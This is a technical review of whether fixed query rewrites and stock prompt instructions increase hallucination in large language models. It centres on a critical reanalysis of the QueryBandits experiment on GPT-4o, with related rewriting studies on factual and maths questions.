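# Can zero-shot prompting and fixed query rewriting increase hallucination?

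## What is being compared with what

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Retraining a model to hallucinate less is expensive, and it is impossible for a company that only rents access to someone else's model. Many developers therefore change the model's input instead, by having their software reword the user's question or add a stock instruction. Whether this increases hallucination depends on what counts as a false answer and on what baseline the results are compared with.

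Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) discuss the question "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?" at length in *Rephrase and Respond*. The answer is yes, because she was born in August, the eighth month.

A developer can send this question as it stands. This *unaltered question* is the baseline for every later comparison. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, sometimes replied that August is an odd month. Some of its explanations suggested that it had read "even month" as a month with an even number of days, and August has 31.

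The developer can instead have a model reword the question and then answer the new version, the *rewrite*. A good rewrite might ask whether Mother Teresa was born in an even-numbered month, counting January as 1, while a bad one might ask whether her birth month has an even number of days. The bad rewrite also looks like a clarification, but it changes the correct answer from yes to no.

The developer can also keep the question and add an instruction. The best known is "think step by step", an example of *chain-of-thought prompting*. The model may then write that the month was August, which is month eight, and that eight is even. It may instead write that August has 31 days and reach the wrong answer with a longer argument. Added instructions need not concern reasoning. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) appended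 the scoring rule to each factual question, so that the prompt included the conditions under which declining to answer would score better than guessing. Their baseline was the question alone.

An alteration is *fixed* if every question gets the same one. A *fixed rewrite* applies one rewriting instruction to all questions; papers often call this static prompting. In *adaptive rewriting*, whether or how a question is rewritten depends on the question.

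### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The pick usually involves some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers when sent twice. Rewording the prompt changes the probabilities themselves, even when a human reader would see no difference in meaning. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists prompt sensitivity among the influences at work when a model answers, rather than those that come from its data or training.

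In a small demonstration in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation of why the model gave a date when it could have answered "I don't know". The first part concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model picks up spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so when the text mentions a birthday once or never, the model has little to go on except what birthdays look like. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this stage leads to false output. They treat the model as a classifier that must sort valid statements from false ones,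 and show that its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes, less some correction terms. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. The bound holds for models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, which is roughly what the first stage of training produces.

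Later training could in principle teach the model to *abstain*, that is, to decline to answer or say that it does not know. The second part of the explanation is that most tests don't reward this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average and an abstention scores zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

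When a model has learned a fact well, rewording the question seldom changes the answer, because one answer is far more probable than the rest. When the model is guessing, several answers may be about equally probable, so a trivial change in the question may be enough to produce a different answer, which can be better or worse than the original.

### What counts as a hallucination

The definition of hallucination that fits most of this literature is a fluent answer that states something false or unsupported. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Lamba and colleagues also include content that contradicts itself.

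Few of the experiments on prompts measure hallucination directly. Most check whether the final answer matches a reference answer, often using a *model judge*, a second language model that marks answers right or wrong. Wrong answers and hallucinations overlap a good deal, but each can occur without the other. On the Mother Teresa question, "Yes, she was born in October" is marked right although she was born in August, and "No, August has 31 days" is marked wrong although August does have 31 days. If a model picks option B in a multiple-choice test when the answer is C, it has made an error, but it is hard to say whether it has also hallucinated, because it has stated almost nothing. A rise in wrong answers is therefore good evidence about hallucination when the questions ask for facts in free text, and weaker evidence when they ask for a letter or a sum.

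When a system gives the model a document along with the question, an answer can also fail by departing from that document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) separates factuality, which is correctness about the world, from faithfulness, which is adherence to the supplied text. In its example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary states that the agency rejected it. That summary is both unfaithful and false. If the article itself were mistaken, a summary that corrected the mistake would be accurate but unfaithful.

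Abstentions need to be reported separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini gives slightly more right answers than the other model, but nearly three times as many false ones. Two prompts given to the same model can differ in the same way, so an experiment that reports only accuracy may miss a large change in hallucination.

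### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

A "shot" usually means a worked example. A few-shot prompt shows the model several questions with their answers before the real one, and a zero-shot prompt shows none. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) follows this usage when it contrasts prompts that contain human-written examples of reasoning with a zero-shot setting, in which the answer opens with "Let's think step by step". Deng and colleagues also use "zero-shot" this way, both for GPT-4's accuracy on the original questions and for its accuracy when told to rephrase them first.

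In that sense, the unaltered Mother Teresa question, the same question with "think step by step" attached, and the rewrite are all zero-shot prompts. Asking whether zero-shot prompting increases hallucination therefore means comparing it with prompting that includes worked examples, which is a different topic.

*QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a paper from JPMorgan AI Research, states that "zero-shot prompting can cause more severe hallucinations". The experiment compared fixed rewriting instructions, such as "paraphrase" and "expand", with a baseline in which the model received the question without a rewrite. Anyone who meets the claim second-hand in this wording could easily conclude that asking a chatbot a plain question makes hallucination more likely, when the plain question was actually the baseline. A fuller version of the work, *No One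 Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026), states much more clearly that fixed rewrites can worsen hallucination, though its description of the experiment still lists "zero-shot prompting" separately from the baseline without rewriting.

### From question to rewrite to answer

Call the question as received x, the rewrite x′ and the answer y. The rewriting route is then

x → x′ → y

A model rewrites the question x as x′, and the same model or another one then generates the answer y from x′. With their "paraphrase" instruction, Cho and colleagues tell the first model to make the question clearer and vary its vocabulary while keeping the meaning, names, numbers, units and constraints. The model must output only the rewritten question.

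The answering model then receives only x′. If the rewrite has dropped a condition, narrowed a term or settled an ambiguity the wrong way, the model can't detect the error from its prompt. Its answer is still marked against x. For example, if x′ is "Does Mother Teresa's birth month have an even number of days?", then "No" is the correct answer to x′ but the wrong answer to x, the question the user asked.

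Errors can therefore enter when the query is rewritten or when the model answers it. The rewriting may change the meaning of x. Even if x′ means the same as x, the new wording may lead to a worse answer because it shifts the model's output probabilities. A count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between these errors, but they need different fixes, since a more careful rewriter would help with the first and might not help with the second.

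Some systems keep x in the answering model's prompt. The two-step method of Deng and colleagues gives the model both the original and the rewrite, and asks it to use its answer to the rewrite in answering the original. In their one-step method, a single model rephrases the question and answers it in one response. A poor rewrite can mislead these systems too, but the model can still use the user's own words to correct it. Good results from these systems are therefore weak evidence about software that passes on x′ alone.

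Models may have seen well-known test questions during training, so researchers often substitute *perturbed questions*, reworded versions that are meant to keep the meaning. Cho and colleagues did this in their main experiment. Their baseline question, x, is "unaltered" in that no rewriting step changed it before it reached the answering model, but its wording differs from that of the original test question.

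### Repaired and broken answers

In this invented example, a developer asks a model each of 100 questions twice, once as originally worded and once after a fixed rewrite, and then sorts the pairs of answers.

| | Right with the rewrite | Wrong with the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when unaltered** | 50 stay right | 20 broken |
| **Wrong when unaltered** | 21 repaired | 9 stay wrong |

A *repaired* answer goes from wrong to right when the prompt changes, and a *broken* answer goes from right to wrong. Errors without the rewrite are the repaired answers plus those that stay wrong, here 21 + 9 = 30. Errors with the rewrite are the broken answers plus those that stay wrong, 20 + 9 = 29. The answers that stay wrong cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

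change in errors = broken − repaired

or 20 − 21 = −1. Accuracy has crept up from 70% to 71%, and a developer watching only that number would call the rewrite harmless. Yet of the 70 users who would have had a right answer, 20 now have a wrong one. A second rewrite that broke one answer and repaired two would show the same 71%.

The averages also don't show how many answers were broken. With 30 errors before and 29 after, anywhere from 0 to 29 correct answers could have become wrong. Finding the number requires comparing the two answers to each question, which readers can't do if a paper reports only average accuracy for each prompt.

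"Can rewriting increase hallucination?" can therefore mean two things. It can mean whether a fixed rewrite increases the total number of errors, by breaking more answers than it repairs. It can also mean whether the rewrite causes an error on at least one question that the model would otherwise have got right. Almost any change to a prompt will cause at least one such error if the set of questions is large. The choice of a default depends on the total, but each new error still matters to the person who asked the question.

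The same pattern may also appear in real data. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, average accuracy was 0.681 without rewriting and 0.682 with the paraphrase instruction, yet the paraphrased version scored strictly higher on 44.9% of questions. Each question's score combines a model judge's verdict with two measures of how closely the answer's wording resembles the reference. A change of phrasing alone can therefore alter the score, so the 44.9% is not a count of repaired answers. It does suggest that many individual scores changed even though the average barely did.

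Some of the changes in any such table would occur without a rewrite. If a model is guessing on a set of questions, with an even chance of being right each time, and each question is sent twice, word for word, then on average a quarter of the answers will go from right to wrong and another quarter from wrong to right. A careful researcher would therefore also send the original questions twice, and measure how many more answers go from right to wrong with the rewrite than with repetition alone.

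If the model may decline to answer, the table needs a third row and a third column for abstentions. Errors can then also rise because "I don't know" turns into a false answer, or fall because a false answer turns into "I don't know". A count of hallucinations has to include both changes, which counting only right answers would miss because that number stays the same.

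## The experiment behind the claim: five fixed rewrites tested on GPT-4o

The claim that fixed rewriting can increase hallucination rests largely on one experiment at JPMorgan AI Research. Cho and colleagues described it in a workshop paper in August 2025 and in a fuller conference paper in February 2026, which reported the same overall totals. They mainly studied QueryBandits, an adaptive system that picks one of five rewriting instructions for each question. For comparison, they also applied each instruction to every question and sent the questions without rewriting them. The evidence on fixed rewrites comes from these comparison runs.

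The experiment used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer the questions. The questions came from 13 benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions with reference answers. Their subjects include school science, trivia, arithmetic, physical common sense and popular misconceptions. Three of the benchmarks appeared in two formats, such as multiple choice and free text, so there were 16 datasets of about 1,050 questions each.

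The team compared 15 methods: nine learning algorithms, the five fixed rewrites and no rewrite. The papers' phrase "zero-shot prompting" must mean the five fixed rewrites, because nothing else in the comparison fits it.

### The five instructions

All five instructions require the rewriting model to keep the user's intent and output only the new question. Three also include directions for questions that lack a detail.

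| Instruction | Task | If a detail is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Improve clarity and vary the vocabulary, without adding or removing information | No provision |
| Simplify | Remove nested clauses and use short, concrete phrasing | No provision |
| Disambiguate | Replace vague pronouns and time expressions with explicit ones | Insert a placeholder for the entity or date |
| Expand | Make implicit context explicit and add attributes, such as timeframe or location, that the question entails | Insert a placeholder for the timeframe, location or similar |
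| Clarify terms | Add a short definition after each technical term | Insert a placeholder asking for the definition |

The square-bracketed placeholders are meant to stop the rewriting model from inventing details, but as a result the answering model may receive a question with a gap in it.

### Scoring an answer

Each answer received a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × fuzzy match + 0.1 × BLEU-1

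The judge term is 1 if a version of GPT-4o rates the answer as consistent with the reference, and 0 otherwise. Fuzzy match measures how similar the two texts are as sets of words. BLEU-1 is the share of words in the answer that also appear in the reference.

Suppose the reference answer is "August" and the model writes "She was born in August". The judge term is 1. BLEU-1 is 0.2, because one of its five words matches. If the fuzzy match is 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.77. The single word "August" would have scored 1, although it is no more accurate.

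A learning algorithm can learn more from a graded score than from a right-or-wrong label, because the score gives partial credit for near misses. The score also matches human judgement well on single answers. Cho and colleagues checked it against 100 answers that people had labelled right or wrong, and later against 1,000. In the larger check, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 97% of the time. Small changes in the average score are harder to interpret, because wording alone can cause them.

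The averages that the papers call "accuracy" appear to be averages of the composite score, as the arithmetic at the end of this section shows. A value of 0.681 does not mean that GPT-4o answered 68.1% of the questions correctly.

### Bandits and regret

In the "multi-armed bandit", a standard problem in statistics, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. At each pull, the gambler can play the machine that has paid best so far or try another to learn more about it. In QueryBandits, each machine, or arm, is a rewriting instruction, each pull is a question, and the payout is the answer's score. Using a fixed rewrite is equivalent to playing the same machine every time.

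*Regret* is the cost of a choice compared with the best choice available:

regret = best score available − score obtained

If the five rewrites of a question would lead to scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, choosing the last has a regret of 0.6, the difference between its score and the best one. An experimenter can calculate this by running all five rewrites, but a live service can't because it runs only one.

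The claim that fixed rewrites can worsen hallucination is based on total regret. With no rewrite, the total over a run of about 1,050 questions was 225.85. Three fixed rewrites had higher totals: 241.25 for disambiguate, 243.35 for clarify terms and 315.71 for expand. Paraphrase and simplify had slightly lower totals than no rewrite, at 222.56 and 224.42.

### Results of the fixed rewrites

On the same questions, a higher average score means a lower average regret, so the two averages can be read together. The table's count of datasets on which each rewrite did worse comes from the per-dataset regret figures.

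| Method | Average score | Change | Datasets worse than no rewrite | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 0.681 | | | |
| Paraphrase | 0.682 | +0.001 | 9 of 16 | 44.9% |
| Simplify | 0.682 | +0.001 | 8 of 16 | 50.1% |
| Disambiguate | 0.661 | −0.020 | 13 of 16 | 42.4% |
| Clarify terms | 0.658 | −0.023 | 15 of 16 | 38.2% |
| Expand | 0.619 | −0.062 | 15 of 16 | 27.2% |

The paraphrase and simplify rewrites made no difference on average, while the other three lowered the score. The losses are unlikely to be due to chance. Each average covers about 16,800 questions, and scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. If the questions are independent, two equally good methods would therefore seldom differ by more than about 0.011, and the smallest of the three losses is nearly twice that.

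The win rate is the share of questions on which a method scored higher than no rewrite. Ties don't count as wins, so a rate below 50% doesn't prove that a rewrite lost more often than it won. Simplify won on half the questions but gained almost nothing on average, so its total losses must have been about as large as its total gains. According to the workshop paper, this measure used 100 test questions. With so few, 44.9% is hard to tell apart from 40% or 50%, though 27.2% is clearly low.

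Expansion did the most damage on OpenBookQA, a test of school science, where the average score fell from 0.735 to 0.553. The average score also fell from 0.717 to 0.561 on PIQA, which asks how to do everyday physical tasks, and from 0.807 to 0.679 on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Expansion clearly hurt results on several other datasets too, raising average regret by 0.105 on the version of SQuAD in which the model copies its answer from a passage, and by 0.085 on ARC-Challenge, another science test. Expansion hardly mattered on a few datasets. Average regret rose by 0.008 on MathQA and by 0.003 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and fell by 0.007 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

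The three worst datasets are all multiple choice. Expansion raised regret by an average of 0.081 across the nine multiple-choice datasets, counting BoolQ, and by 0.029 across the six in which the model answers in its own words. But a wrong multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence of hallucination than a wrong free-form answer.

The wording of the answers may also explain more of the smaller loss than of the larger one. The two similarity measures contribute at most 0.4 to each score. For wording alone to cause the 0.182 loss on OpenBookQA, expansion would have had to remove nearly half of that 0.4, which is implausible, so the model probably chose more wrong options. The smaller loss, 0.029, is only about 7% of the 0.4. Expanded questions may have led to longer answers that matched the short references less well.

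TriviaQA is the dataset closest to this report's question because its answers are facts written in free text. All five fixed rewrites had 0.014 to 0.036 higher regret there than no rewrite. With about 1,050 questions, chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 0.044 between two equally good methods, so none of these differences is convincing alone. The agreement among the five results adds less evidence than it seems to, because all five comparisons use the same baseline run, and a lucky baseline would make every rewrite look bad. On BoolQ, all five rewrites did better than the original wording.

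These results support the fairly narrow claim that some fixed rewrites, especially expansion, lowered GPT-4o's average score on this collection of questions. The evidence that wrong answers increased is strongest for multiple-choice questions. It is less certain whether expansion also made the model state more falsehoods in free text.

### Why expansion might do harm

The experiment didn't isolate a cause, so the explanations here are conjectures. One is that placeholders may have lowered the average score. It fell only with the three instructions that allow them: disambiguate, expand and clarify terms. The other two, paraphrase and simplify, don't provide for placeholders.

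In an invented example, a routine school question about photosynthesis asks "Which gas do plants take in?" The expected answer is carbon dioxide, and oxygen is among the other options. An expanded version might read "Which gas do plants take in during [TIMEFRAME] at [LOCATION]?" This wording suggests that the answer depends on the time of day, which is true because plants take in oxygen at night. A model that tries to fill in the placeholders could therefore choose oxygen.

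This explanation fits the pattern, but so does a simpler one. The same three instructions call for adding or specifying something, and any addition can change the question, even without a placeholder. Counting the rewrites that contained placeholders and comparing their scores with the rest would help separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would be to rerun the expand instruction without the placeholder provision.

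The question format may also have mattered, because many multiple-choice questions make full sense only alongside their options. In PIQA, for example, the question states a goal and the options describe two ways to reach it. A rewrite that adds a location or purpose to the goal may make the wrong option look more suitable. A rewrite may also turn an unfinished sentence into a complete question that neither option answers. This would explain why rewriting did less harm on free-text questions.

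Expansion did especially badly on ambiguous questions. Cho and colleagues suggest that a vague question gives the rewriting model nothing definite to expand, so the extra terms only add noise.

### How the questions were chosen

For each benchmark question in the experiment, Cho and colleagues produced five perturbed versions, using a model judge and measures of word overlap to check that each preserved the meaning. They kept the question only if GPT-4o answered the original correctly and one, two or three of the perturbed versions incorrectly. They then used a perturbed version as the incoming question.

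The filter therefore partly determines how high the baseline score can be. If incoming questions are chosen at random from the five perturbed versions, GPT-4o should answer between 40% and 80% of them correctly before any rewriting. An average score of 0.681 is unsurprising with this filter, and it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o is wrong in ordinary use.

The filter also removes the questions on which rewriting would matter least. It drops any question that GPT-4o answers correctly in all five versions, and any that it gets wrong in the original form. GPT-4o is known to be sensitive to the wording of the remaining questions, so rewriting them can correct or spoil more answers than usual. A developer who applied the expand instruction to everyday questions might therefore see a much smaller loss than 0.062.

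The filter is also more likely to keep a question if one of its five versions accidentally changes the meaning, even if the checks on meaning catch most such versions. GPT-4o may answer the changed question correctly, but its answer will differ from the reference and count as wrong, and that one error is enough to meet the filter's requirement. If the faulty version then becomes the incoming question, a faithful rewrite keeps the changed meaning.

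A machine has already reworded the incoming questions once, so the fixed rewrite is a second rewording. This doesn't make the comparison between rewriting and not rewriting unfair, since both methods start from the same questions. But people's own questions might be vague in different ways, and a rewrite might help or harm them differently.

### The run on original benchmark wording

In another run, the team used the benchmark questions in their original wording and gave the learning algorithms a sixth option, leaving the question unchanged. The algorithms that considered a question's features soon chose that option almost every time, and it scored highest on several datasets. The team added in the later version that rewriting rarely improved accuracy in these trials.

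Cho and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. If GPT-4o had seen the exact questions in training, the familiar wording would help it answer correctly, and any rewrite would lose that advantage. They therefore switched to perturbed questions. In their view, the result reflects the benchmarks and doesn't show that rewriting is harmful in itself.

Memorisation is plausible, but other explanations would fit the same result. Benchmark questions have usually gone through some editing. If a question is already clear, a rewrite has little to improve and can still introduce a mistake. GPT-4o would then do best with the original wording even if it had never seen the question before.

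The choice of questions could also be responsible. If the team kept the requirement that GPT-4o answer the original question correctly, its accuracy without rewriting would be nearly perfect. Rewriting could then make correct answers wrong, but there would be almost no wrong answers to correct. The description of this run doesn't make clear whether the requirement applied.

Newly written questions could help distinguish between these explanations. GPT-4o could not have memorised them, so if it still did best without a rewrite, memorisation could not be the reason. If rewriting helped on these questions, that would support the team's explanation. Perturbed questions are a weaker test because changing a question removes the familiar wording but may also make the question worse.

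This run matters for choosing a default because the main experiment didn't let the learning algorithms leave a question unchanged, although a real system could easily include that option. When the option was available and the questions were well written, the algorithms nearly always chose it.

### Choosing a rewrite from the features of a question

QueryBandits is meant to avoid the harm from fixed rewrites by matching the rewrite instruction to the question. GPT-4o first labels each question for 17 yes/no features, such as whether it contains a negation, a rare word, a word with several meanings, or a limit on time or place. The algorithm receives only these labels, not the question's text.

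The best-performing version uses Thompson sampling. For each instruction, the algorithm keeps 17 weights, one per feature, and an estimate of their uncertainty. When a question arrives, the algorithm randomly draws a plausible set of weights for each instruction and adds up the weights of the features that the question has. It picks the instruction with the highest total, then uses the resulting score to update that instruction's weights. Early draws vary widely, so the algorithm tries every instruction. As the uncertainty shrinks, it increasingly picks the instructions that have scored well.

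The learned weights suggest which questions suit which rewrites:

| Instruction | Most favourable feature | Least favourable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A clearly answerable question | A built-in assumption |
| Simplify | An indirect request, such as "Can you pass the salt?" | A superlative, such as "fastest" |
| Disambiguate | Several subordinate clauses | A word with several meanings |
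| Expand | Explicit limits on time, place or quantity | Ambiguous phrasing |
| Clarify terms | Rare words | Several subordinate clauses |

Cho and colleagues explain some of these pairings in terms of lost meaning. If simplifying a question removes a superlative, it also removes the comparison being asked about. If a word such as "bank" has several senses, the disambiguating rewrite may use the wrong one. A fixed rewrite could cause errors in these ways, but the weights are correlations and don't establish that it did. The method also treats the features as independent, so it can't detect when two of them are harmful only in combination.

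Some of the strongest features are of little use for choosing a rewrite because they identify hard questions rather than favour one rewrite over another. Clearly answerable questions scored about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale, and ambiguous ones scored about 15 to 18 points lower, whichever rewrite the algorithm used.

Expansion can also repair answers. In the workshop paper's opening example, GPT-4o had to count the integers between 6 and 74/5 (14.8). It answered eight before expansion and nine after, which the paper treats as correct. Only the second count includes 6 itself, so the supposed hallucination was a disagreement about whether to include the starting number.

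### The headline percentages

The abstract by Cho and colleagues reports that the best algorithm beat the paraphrase and expand instructions "by 42.6% and 60.3% respectively". Readers could take this to mean that hallucinations fell by those percentages. The figures are differences between win rates. The algorithm scored higher than no rewrite on 87.5% of questions, compared with 44.9% for paraphrase and 27.2% for expand, and

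87.5 − 44.9 = 42.6
87.5 − 27.2 = 60.3

Both results are in percentage points and measure how often a method beat the baseline, not by how much. The adaptive method had a much smaller advantage in average score, with 0.766 against 0.681 for no rewrite and 0.682 for paraphrase.

The workshop paper also describes an "order-of-magnitude" reduction in regret, but in its totals regret fell by about 40%, from 225.85 with no rewrite to 135.84 with the best algorithm.

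### A check on the published tables

The adaptive method's advantage may be even smaller. Regret is the best available score minus the score obtained, and the best available score depends only on the question. On any one dataset, average score plus average regret should therefore be the same for every method.

The later version reports both quantities for each dataset. Here they are for three of them, with contextual Thompson sampling as the adaptive method:

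| Dataset | Method | Score | Regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | No rewrite | 0.816 | 0.095 | 0.911 |
| | Expand | 0.731 | 0.180 | 0.911 |
| | Adaptive | 0.884 | 0.121 | 1.005 |
| OpenBookQA | No rewrite | 0.735 | 0.160 | 0.895 |
| | Expand | 0.553 | 0.341 | 0.894 |
| | Adaptive | 0.793 | 0.188 | 0.981 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | No rewrite | 0.807 | 0.099 | 0.906 |
| | Expand | 0.679 | 0.227 | 0.906 |
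| | Adaptive | 0.852 | 0.151 | 1.003 |

The sums for "no rewrite" and "expand" agree to within rounding. The sums for the adaptive method are too high by 0.094, 0.086 and 0.097. Two of those sums are above 1, which is impossible for an average of scores capped at 1.

The likely source of the excess is a bonus for variety. One of the study's performance measures adds up to 0.1 per question to a method's score, depending on how evenly the method has used the five instructions:

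adjusted score = score + 0.1 × H

H is the normalised entropy of the choices so far. It is 0 if the method has always used the same instruction and 1 if it has used all five equally often. The adaptive algorithms spread their choices widely. If an algorithm used the five instructions on 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of questions, H would be 0.96 and the bonus 0.096, which is very close to the excess in the table.

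The pattern holds across all 16 datasets. The best-scoring adaptive method on each has an excess between 0.086 and 0.099, just below the maximum bonus. Another version of Thompson sampling ignores the features and concentrates more on a single instruction. Its excess on multiple-choice TruthfulQA is lower, at 0.065, as expected, because less varied choices receive a smaller bonus.

Averaged over the datasets, the adaptive method's score (0.766) and regret (0.153) add up to 0.919, while those for no rewrite (0.681 and 0.144) add up to 0.825. Subtracting the 0.094 difference from the adaptive method's score leaves 0.672, slightly below the score for no rewrite. The adaptive method's regret is also slightly worse. Most or all of the apparent gain from adaptive rewriting may therefore be a reward for using a variety of instructions.

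The later version gives another reason why the adaptive methods have both higher scores and higher regret: they do slightly worse early on, while they are still learning, but are more accurate by the end. This is possible if the scores were measured at the end of the run and the regret over the whole run. But it doesn't explain why the excess comes so close to 0.1 on every dataset without ever exceeding it.

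Each method's total reward and total regret add up to about 955 for all 15 methods, including the adaptive ones. This could mean that neither total includes the bonus and that the adaptive advantage is real. It could also mean that the team calculated regret from rewards that already included the bonus, so the bonus cancels out when the two totals are added.

The size of the total supports the second reading. A total of 955 over 1,050 questions gives an average best score of about 0.91, while the figures for individual datasets imply about 0.825. A bonus of slightly less than 0.1 would account for most of the gap. However, the reward totals include the bonus by definition, and the adaptive method's lead over the no-rewrite baseline is almost the same in those totals (0.086 per question) as in "accuracy" (0.085). If the accuracy figures left out the bonus, the lead in reward should be roughly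 twice the lead in accuracy. Only the individual scores could show which reading is right.

The same bonus might have inflated the 87.5% win rate. Adding nearly 0.1 to one side of each comparison would turn every tie, and any loss smaller than the bonus, into a win. The bonus doesn't appear in the formula for the win rate, so this is a conjecture.

The answer doesn't affect the comparison between fixed rewrites and no rewrite, because a method that always does the same thing has zero entropy and earns no bonus. For all five fixed rewrites and for no rewrite, average score plus average regret is 0.825 or 0.826, as expected. Expansion's loss of 0.062 therefore holds even if the adaptive method's gain disappears.

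## Other trials of rewriting a question before answering it

There is a general reason to expect losses like those Cho and colleagues found. A rewriter that sees only the question can lose information about what the user wants, but it cannot gain any. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. As before, x is the question and x′ is the rewrite. If A is the answer the user is after, then

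I(A; x′) ≤ I(A; x)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality holds whenever the rewriter learns about A only through x. If a question mentions a "bank" and nothing in it indicates which kind, a rewriter can only guess. The two sides are equal only if the rewrite keeps everything in x that bears on A.

The inequality compares what an ideal reader could work out from each text, and no rewrite could help such a reader. A rewrite can still help real readers, including answering models, because they don't make full use of every question. "MCMXLIV minus CMXCIX" and "1944 minus 999" contain the same information, but most people will get the second one right more often.

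*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) shows that language models have similar trouble with medical cases. In one case, a shopkeeper has Pick's disease, a form of dementia. When the case was written in clinical prose that ruled out hallucinations, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In another version, the patient says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Only two models chose correctly, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations. When the models first rewrote this account as a clinical note and answered from that, eight were right again. The patient had already denied seeing things, so the models only had to state the denial more plainly in the note.

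A rewrite can therefore drop information from the question and also make the rest easier to use. Trials get different results because accuracy depends on the balance of these two effects.

### The early case for rewriting

The best-known evidence for rewriting comes from Deng and colleagues. GPT-4 rephrased each question and answered it in the same response, and its average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%.

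| Task | Original question | Rephrase, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 58.1% | 84.0% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 21.4% | 86.8% |
| Is the coin still heads up? | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Commonsense multiple choice | 84.1% | 85.5% |

The exact instruction mattered little, since four other wordings gave averages between 87.2% and 89.0%. But GPT-4 still had the original question when it answered. The largest gain came when it was asked for the last letters of four names, where accuracy quadrupled. That request is hard to misunderstand, so ambiguity can't easily explain the gain. GPT-4 also wrote more text before answering, which may itself have helped. It usually got the commonsense questions right without rewriting, and the gain there was about three questions out of 220.

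*"Sorry, Come Again?" Prompting* (Rawte, Priya and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring hallucination. The researchers gave 21 models prompts from New York Times tweets and looked for false people, places, numbers and times in the output. GPT-3 writes up to five paraphrases of each prompt, and the software picks one for each answering model. It estimates how strongly each word influences that model's output, and favours paraphrases whose words all seem to affect the output and whose topic matches the original. It may also keep the original wording.

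Web sources supported more of the output in all four categories. However, the results combine paraphrasing with extra training on a special pause marker, so the effect of paraphrasing alone is hard to isolate. The method is also adaptive. Rawte and colleagues found that a paraphrase suited to one model may not suit another, which is an argument against using the same rewrite everywhere. In their evaluation, only about 88% of GPT-3's paraphrases were correct.

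### Settled and unsettled answers

Rewriting a question may help or harm depending on how consistently the model answers it. In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) sampled six answers to each maths problem and called a problem stable if at least five agreed. They then compared one attempt at the original problem with one attempt at a rewritten version. On all three benchmarks in this analysis, rewriting lowered accuracy on the stable problems and raised it on the unstable ones.

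Drawing six answers per problem takes a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues' system, PIVOT, uses a test that needs fewer. It draws two answers and stops if they agree. If they differ, it draws two more. It rewrites the problem only if the second pair also disagrees, then solves the rewrite once. Lin and colleagues found the same reversal when they sorted problems this way for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each cell shows accuracy on the original problem and then on the rewrite.

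| Benchmark | First two answers agree | Neither pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.2% → 93.4% | 33.3% → 68.3% |
| Gaokao, in English | 87.3% → 85.8% | 20.0% → 58.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 63.4% → 61.1% | 4.1% → 27.8% |

Rewriting also did better than a single answer to the original question where only the second pair agreed. All these scores come from new answers generated after the sorting, so the gains on the right are not just due to lucky second attempts.

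The losses are small. In one run with published group sizes, the first two answers agreed on 412, 316 and 475 problems. If the groups in the table are about as large, rewriting lost roughly 3, 5 and 11 right answers on the three benchmarks. Chance could explain losses this small, though they appear on all three benchmarks. The gains in the table's right-hand column come to about 22, 19 and 35 problems, from much smaller groups. This trial suggests that rewriting can introduce errors on problems where the first two answers agreed, but with these group sizes, a fixed rewrite of every problem would still have raised overall accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points on each benchmark.

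Choosing the right problems to rewrite did better still. PIVOT averaged 79.3% on the three benchmarks, while a version that rewrote the same number of problems but assigned treatments at random averaged 72.6%.

Rewriting may have helped partly by leading to shorter solutions that fit within the answer limit, which was about 8,000 tokens in the main trials, rather than by making the questions clearer. Doubling this limit raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the original OlympiadBench problems from 46.4% to 60.7%, so many failures under the lower limit were probably unfinished solutions. With the higher limit, PIVOT's lead over a single answer on this benchmark shrank from 15.5 points to 6.6.

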